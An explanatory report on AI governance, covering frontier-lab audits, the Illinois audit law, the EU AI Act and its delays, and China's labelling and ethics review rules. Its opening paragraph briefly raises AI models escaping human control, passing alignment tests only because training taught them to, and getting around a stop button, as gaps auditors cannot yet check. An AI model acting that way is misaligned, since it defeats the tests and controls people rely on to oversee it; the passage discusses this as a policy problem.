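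Even with better access, auditors still need a criterion to judge against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of auditing AI companies has moved faster than the science. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A model may also do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. An auditor assessing the Chinese aim that AI remain controllable can therefore check whether a stop button works, but can't yet check whether a very capable model would try to get around it.

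### The Illinois law

The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, and either company could decline to renew them after an unwelcome report. In July 2026, however, Illinois adopted the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

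The law provides for an examiner, which neither the EU guidelines nor the Chinese principles did. It should also avoid New York City's worst problem, which is that officials can't tell from outside which of thousands of employers use hiring software. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and everyone knows who they are, so a missing audit would be easy to notice.

The other needs will be harder to meet. An auditor who comes once a year may see less than a METR employee who works in the building, and the companies' models can change several times between visits. The auditors will also need something definite to check. If they audit a developer against its own safety framework, they may find the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised. A developer could then pass every year by promising little, unless Illinois or a standards body decides what such a framework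 must contain.

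## How the principles became standards and law

The EU guidelines are still voluntary, but the EU's AI Act turns several of their requirements into legal duties, and from 2 December 2027 regulators will be able to fine a bank for neglecting them. Chinese officials have relied more on technical standards and, since April 2026, on ethics review. Much of the wording of the 2019 principles reappears in these newer texts, so people who defend voluntary principles often argue that the principles mattered because they became law.

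### The seven requirements in the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it serves a purpose on the Act's list. The list includes hiring, marking exams and judging creditworthiness, so the bank's loan model is high-risk. The Act calls the company that makes such a system its provider, and the bank that uses it the deployer.

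| Requirement in the EU guidelines | Binding duty for high-risk systems | What has no binding duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Human agency and oversight** | Design that lets people override and stop the system (Article 14); competent overseers at the deployer (Article 26) | Proof that overseers catch mistakes |
| **Technical robustness and safety** | Risk management (Article 9); "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Any particular level of accuracy |
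| **Privacy and data governance** | Relevant and representative data (Article 10); privacy stays under data protection law | Little |
| **Transparency** | Technical documents, automatic logs and instructions (Articles 11 to 13); explanations of individual decisions (Article 86) | Choosing a model that people can understand |
| **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness** | Checks for bias in data (Article 10); accessibility for people with disabilities (Article 16) | Diverse teams; consulting the people affected |
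| **Societal and environmental well-being** | Almost none | Sustainability; effects on society and democracy |
| **Accountability** | Quality management (Article 17), an assessment before sale (Article 43), reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | For most purposes on the list, an outside audit |

The Act fills some gaps in the guidelines. Deployers have to keep a system's logs for at least six months, whereas the guidelines set no period. Article 14 now includes the stop button, which was previously only a question in the experts' assessment list. An applicant whom the bank refuses over a repaid debt will be able to ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A company that breaks its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

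The Act also lets providers decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate", though they have to state how accurate their systems are. Article 10 doesn't specify whether an engineer should aim for equal approval rates or equal opportunity. The sixth requirement is the least reflected in the Act. Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have to document the models' energy use, but nobody has to make a high-risk system sustainable.

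The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for a law, refer to the experts' guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Recital 7*, the rules for high-risk systems should take the EU guidelines into account. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI* lists all seven requirements, calls them "non-binding", and says developers should apply them "when possible" in the design and use of AI models. Recitals create no duties by themselves, but *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that courts and authorities use them to interpret a law's articles. A judge deciding what an "appropriate" measure was could therefore consult the guidelines.

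Recital 27 also makes the guidelines a basis for the voluntary codes of conduct in Article 95. Under that article (SpringLex, 2024), a code can cover one system or several with similar purposes, and officials have to consider the needs of small companies when they encourage such codes. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 165*, the codes are meant to persuade makers of lower-risk systems to adopt some or all of the duties for high-risk systems voluntarily. Codes can also cover environmental sustainability and inclusive design, the parts of the guidelines that the binding articles mostly leave out. Most of the guidelines therefore remain voluntary for the maker of a film recommender, as they were in 2019.

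The Act is stricter than the guidelines in one respect, because it covers most of Metzinger and Bergmann's rejected red lines. It bans governments and companies from social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. It allows police to use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, and it requires chatbots to be identified as machines. Of these red lines, only military AI is entirely outside the Act. The final guidelines contained no bans, so the lawmakers could not have copied these limits from them.

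### Later dates and missing standards

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| **2 February 2025** | The original bans |
| **2 August 2025** | Duties for general-purpose models; most of the rules on penalties |
| **2 August 2026** | Most other rules |
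| **2 December 2026** | Two new bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| **2 December 2027** | High-risk duties for the purposes on the list, such as lending and hiring |
| **2 August 2028** | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the last two dates, which were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on 29 June and that the amendments would take effect on 27 July, six days before the bank would have had to comply. As of December 2026, the articles that correspond most closely to the guidelines are therefore law but do not yet apply.

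The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that compliance was more burdensome than lawmakers had expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were set up slowly. It also weakens some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support this. The regulation also narrows the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems that only make a product more convenient or efficient.

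Other amendments ban AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Another change helps companies look for bias. A bank can't easily check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to it, and privacy law normally restricts the use of such data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use this data in exceptional cases. The amendments extend that permission to deployers and to makers of other systems. The new Article 4a, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the use to what is "strictly necessary". Lawmakers thus settled a conflict between privacy and fairness that the European experts had left to developers.

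The missing standards matter because, under EU product law, regulators presume that a provider that follows a harmonised standard has met the matching legal duty. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and the EU published in its Official Journal. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August. The European Parliament counts one harmonised standard by October 2026, on quality management in organisations that provide AI. A provider can use that standard to show that its procedures are sound, but there is still no harmonised standard for testing accuracy or human oversight.

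Vague wording has probably added to the delay. The European experts asked for accuracy without giving a figure, the lawmakers asked for "appropriate" accuracy, and the standards bodies now have to work out what that means in practice. These bodies work largely out of public view. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

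Some critics think the delay solved nothing because the duties are excessive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gained time. Someone who supports the duties and wanted them to apply in 2026 could also complain that the delay solved nothing.

### From a Chinese Framework to a compulsory label

TC260's AI Safety Governance Frameworks are not binding, but Sheehan and Singer describe them as a plan for binding standards. They compare the Frameworks with voluntary guidance from the American standards institute NIST, and expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster. In January 2025, four months after the first Framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0 in September 2025, it invited organisations to help write a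 standard for grading risks. SESEC reports that the Framework sets five risk grades, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

The labelling of AI-generated content has gone furthest toward becoming law. The first Framework called for standards and regulations on both explicit labels that people can notice and implicit ones hidden in the file. TC260's standard, GB 45438-2025, then set checkable requirements. The height of the label text on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side, and a sound recording can be labelled with the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code. The standard is compulsory, as the prefix GB indicates (recommended standards are marked GB/T). The Cyberspace Administration and three other government bodies issued matching rules in March 2025, and both the rules and the standard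 took effect on 1 September. The rules require social media platforms to check files for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find one.

There is less evidence on enforcement. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against the misuse of AI, including unlabelled content. By June it had taken action against more than 3,500 AI products. That figure covers several kinds of offence and predates the standard, so it doesn't show how many companies now label their content properly.

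It is also doubtful that the Framework caused the labelling rules. China had required labels on some AI-generated content since January 2023, under rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar material. The Cyberspace Administration published its draft of the new rules only five days after the first Framework came out, so officials must have been working on both at once. The Framework seems to have announced an existing policy. Risk grading would be a better test of its influence, because TC260 started work on that standard only after the Framework introduced the idea.

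### Ethics review from April 2026

In early April 2026, ten Chinese bodies led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published trial measures on AI ethics review and services. Digital Policy Alert's *China* dates their adoption to 20 March. The measures turn many of the terms in the Chinese principles into questions that must be answered before a research or development project can go ahead.

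Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own AI projects. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* says they must all set up review committees, which is probably too broad. The translation accompanying Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* says they must do so in line with Article 4 of the 2023 measures on ethics review in all of science. Under that article, the Ministry of Science and Technology requires organisations working on AI to set up a committee only if their research touches on ethically sensitive fields. A company that trains a model to sort invoices could reasonably argue that it doesn't need one. An organisation without a committee can send a project that needs review to an outside service centre.

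A committee includes experts in AI, ethics and law, and at least five members have to attend a normal review. They have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, and they usually look at it again within a year. They consider six subjects: human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency and explainability, accountability and traceability, and privacy. Under "controllable and trustworthy" they ask three things:

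1. Is the system robust enough to cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference?
2. Can users control, guide and intervene in its basic operation?
3. Does the project have plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies?

The 2019 principles left open who should hold control, and the second question partly settles this by naming users. If the committee at a software company reviewed an office agent that pays invoices, it would have to ask whether a customer's bookkeeper could stop the payments. But the measures don't specify how quickly the agent would have to stop, or what counts as "basic" operation. They also require that the committee can work independently, but it belongs to the organisation that wants the project to succeed, and an employee on it may still hesitate to reject a product her managers have promised to customers.

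Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts, whom a ministry or provincial authority appoints:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and apps that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

The second category reflects the government's concern with political content, but many projects in it may escape the outside review. Article 26 waives this review where another procedure, such as the registration of recommendation algorithms or generative AI services, already covers ethics. China requires services with the capacity for "social mobilisation" to register, so the registered services overlap with the second category. In its explanation of the measures, the industry ministry presents the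 waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

The measures contain no penalties of their own. Article 32 refers officials to existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The law on scientific progress is the most relevant to a company whose only violation is skipping a review, because it lets officials stop unethical research, recover public money and exclude offenders from publicly funded projects. A company that doesn't use public money has less to fear unless it also breaks a law on data or security. Geopolitechs writes that companies have to submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm, which would give them a stronger reason to comply, but its translation of the measures contains no such clause.

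### A guideline or a regulation

English descriptions of the measures differ on their legal force. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) and Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026) call them a "guideline". CSET's translation of an earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, calls the draft a "regulation". The Chinese title uses *banfa*, usually translated as "measures", which is used for documents of several legal ranks.

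The document's legal status is clearer from how the ten bodies issued it. A Chinese ministry normally makes formal rules through an order signed by its minister, and only the State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations. The industry ministry published the 2026 measures among its notices. The 2023 measures also came with a notice, in which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies told recipients to comply. The 2026 measures are therefore almost certainly what Chinese lawyers call a normative document (*guifanxing wenjian*). They are more than a guideline, because organisations are supposed to obey them and most of their clauses are worded as duties. However, under China's Administrative Penalty Law a normative document can't create penalties as a regulation can, so Article 32 has to rely on other laws.

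### What the pilot has produced

On 9 May 2026 the industry ministry announced a trial of the system in selected cities, to run from 1 June to 30 November. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the trial would begin in regions with national AI pilot zones, and cites algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as reasons for it. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* lists targets including more than five standards, a database of ethical risk cases and at least three expert reviews. Regions that did well would receive publicity and preferential funding.

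The pilot ended only days ago, and the ministry does not appear to have published results. In August, The Beijing News reported from a government press conference that several cities were carrying out reviews and that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards. That total covers the whole field of AI, so most are unrelated to the pilot.

Meeting the targets would also prove little, because a city could set up a committee, hold the reviews and help to write a standard without any developer changing a product. The number of projects that committees rejected or sent back would be more informative, especially with the reasons. In November the economist Jiang Xiaojuan told the founding conference of China's first national society for the ethics of science and technology that the field has consensus but lacks action. According to the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily,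 she said ethical principles are hard to carry out because there are no concrete ways to measure compliance.

### Whether the principles caused the laws

The argument that principles became law is partly true on its face, since the AI Act cites the EU guidelines by name. In China, the expert committee issued the 2021 Ethical Norms to refine and implement its own 2019 principles, according to the text that the Ministry of Science and Technology reproduced. The Norms already used the phrase "controllable and trustworthy", which is now a heading in the ethics review. But a law can repeat the wording of an earlier document and still have been adopted for other reasons.

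Both texts may also have copied from the government's AI plan of July 2017. The fifth Chinese principle calls for the ability to assess and manage the safety of AI, and Shenzhen's health authorities quote almost the same phrase from the plan. The same passage called for laws, ethical norms and policies on AI, so Chinese leaders had decided to have both principles and laws before the expert committee wrote anything.

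A better sign of influence would be a decision that lawmakers might have made differently without the principles. The best example in Europe comes from the pilot of the assessment list. In its white paper of February 2020, the Commission reported as a key result of the feedback that existing laws in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The Commission made all three duties in its 2021 proposal. Its lawyers could have found these gaps without the experts, but the guidelines gave them a list to check existing laws against.

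Other causes explain much of the rest, and privacy law was the earliest. Since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how her data had been used. That right came from the GDPR and did not depend on the guidelines or the AI Act.

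The Act takes its procedures from product safety law, which already required toys, lifts and medical devices to pass an assessment before sale, carry the CE marking and follow harmonised standards. The European experts had proposed none of this in detail. Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* concluded at the time that the experts did not obviously support specific new regulation, though the experts' policy recommendations two months later were more favourable to it.

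The Act changed again in response to chatbots. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models, but the Council and Parliament added one during negotiations that continued after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The bans of 2026 similarly followed the spread of apps that create fake nude images.

Sheehan and Singer argue that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules more than privacy, discrimination or effects on jobs have. This fits the labelling rules well, but the ethics review has another likely source in medicine. Hospitals had review committees long before anyone applied them to algorithms. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and the following July Chinese leaders approved a plan for a national ethics committee. The 2023 measures cover experiments on people and animals as well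 as AI.

The principles probably influenced what the new rules cover more than the decision to have rules or the way officials enforce them. Without the EU guidelines, Europe would very likely still have an AI law based on product safety, but its list of duties might have been different. Experience elsewhere also suggests that principles alone don't produce a law. Canada and the United States endorsed the OECD principles in 2019, but Canada's AI bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the United States has no comparable federal law. South Korea endorsed the same principles and has such a law.

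### Whether soft rules delayed hard ones

Metzinger's charge of ethics washing implies that voluntary principles postponed binding law, and the dates give this some support. More than eight and a half years will have passed between the EU guidelines and the first duties for high-risk AI systems. During the first two years, the Commission could point to the guidelines and the assessment list when asked what it was doing about AI, and companies could say they were already following ethical principles.

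But politicians were soon calling for legislation despite the guidelines. In July 2019, three months after the Commission published them, its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. She produced the white paper instead, and the legislative proposal followed in April 2021. Negotiations then took about three years, and companies will have more than three years after that to prepare before the high-risk duties apply. The guidelines can't explain most of that time, except to the extent that the law inherited their vagueness, which made the standards harder to write.

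People who think the principles prepared the way for law can point to the pilot, the vocabulary lawmakers inherited and the practice companies gained. A bank that took the assessment list seriously in 2020 would already have some of the records and procedures that Articles 9 to 15 require. Two years of guidelines may have both postponed a law and improved it, but nobody can know what the Commission would have proposed in 2019 without them.

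Delay is easier to see in China, where rules on some subjects came much faster than rules on others. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, those on deep synthesis in January 2023 and those on generative AI that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Committees had no duty to ask whether users can control an AI system until 2026, seven years after the principle appeared. Until then, developers mostly had voluntary principles to guide them on how much control users should have. The government could evidently write binding rules quickly when it considered a subject urgent, as it did with online content.
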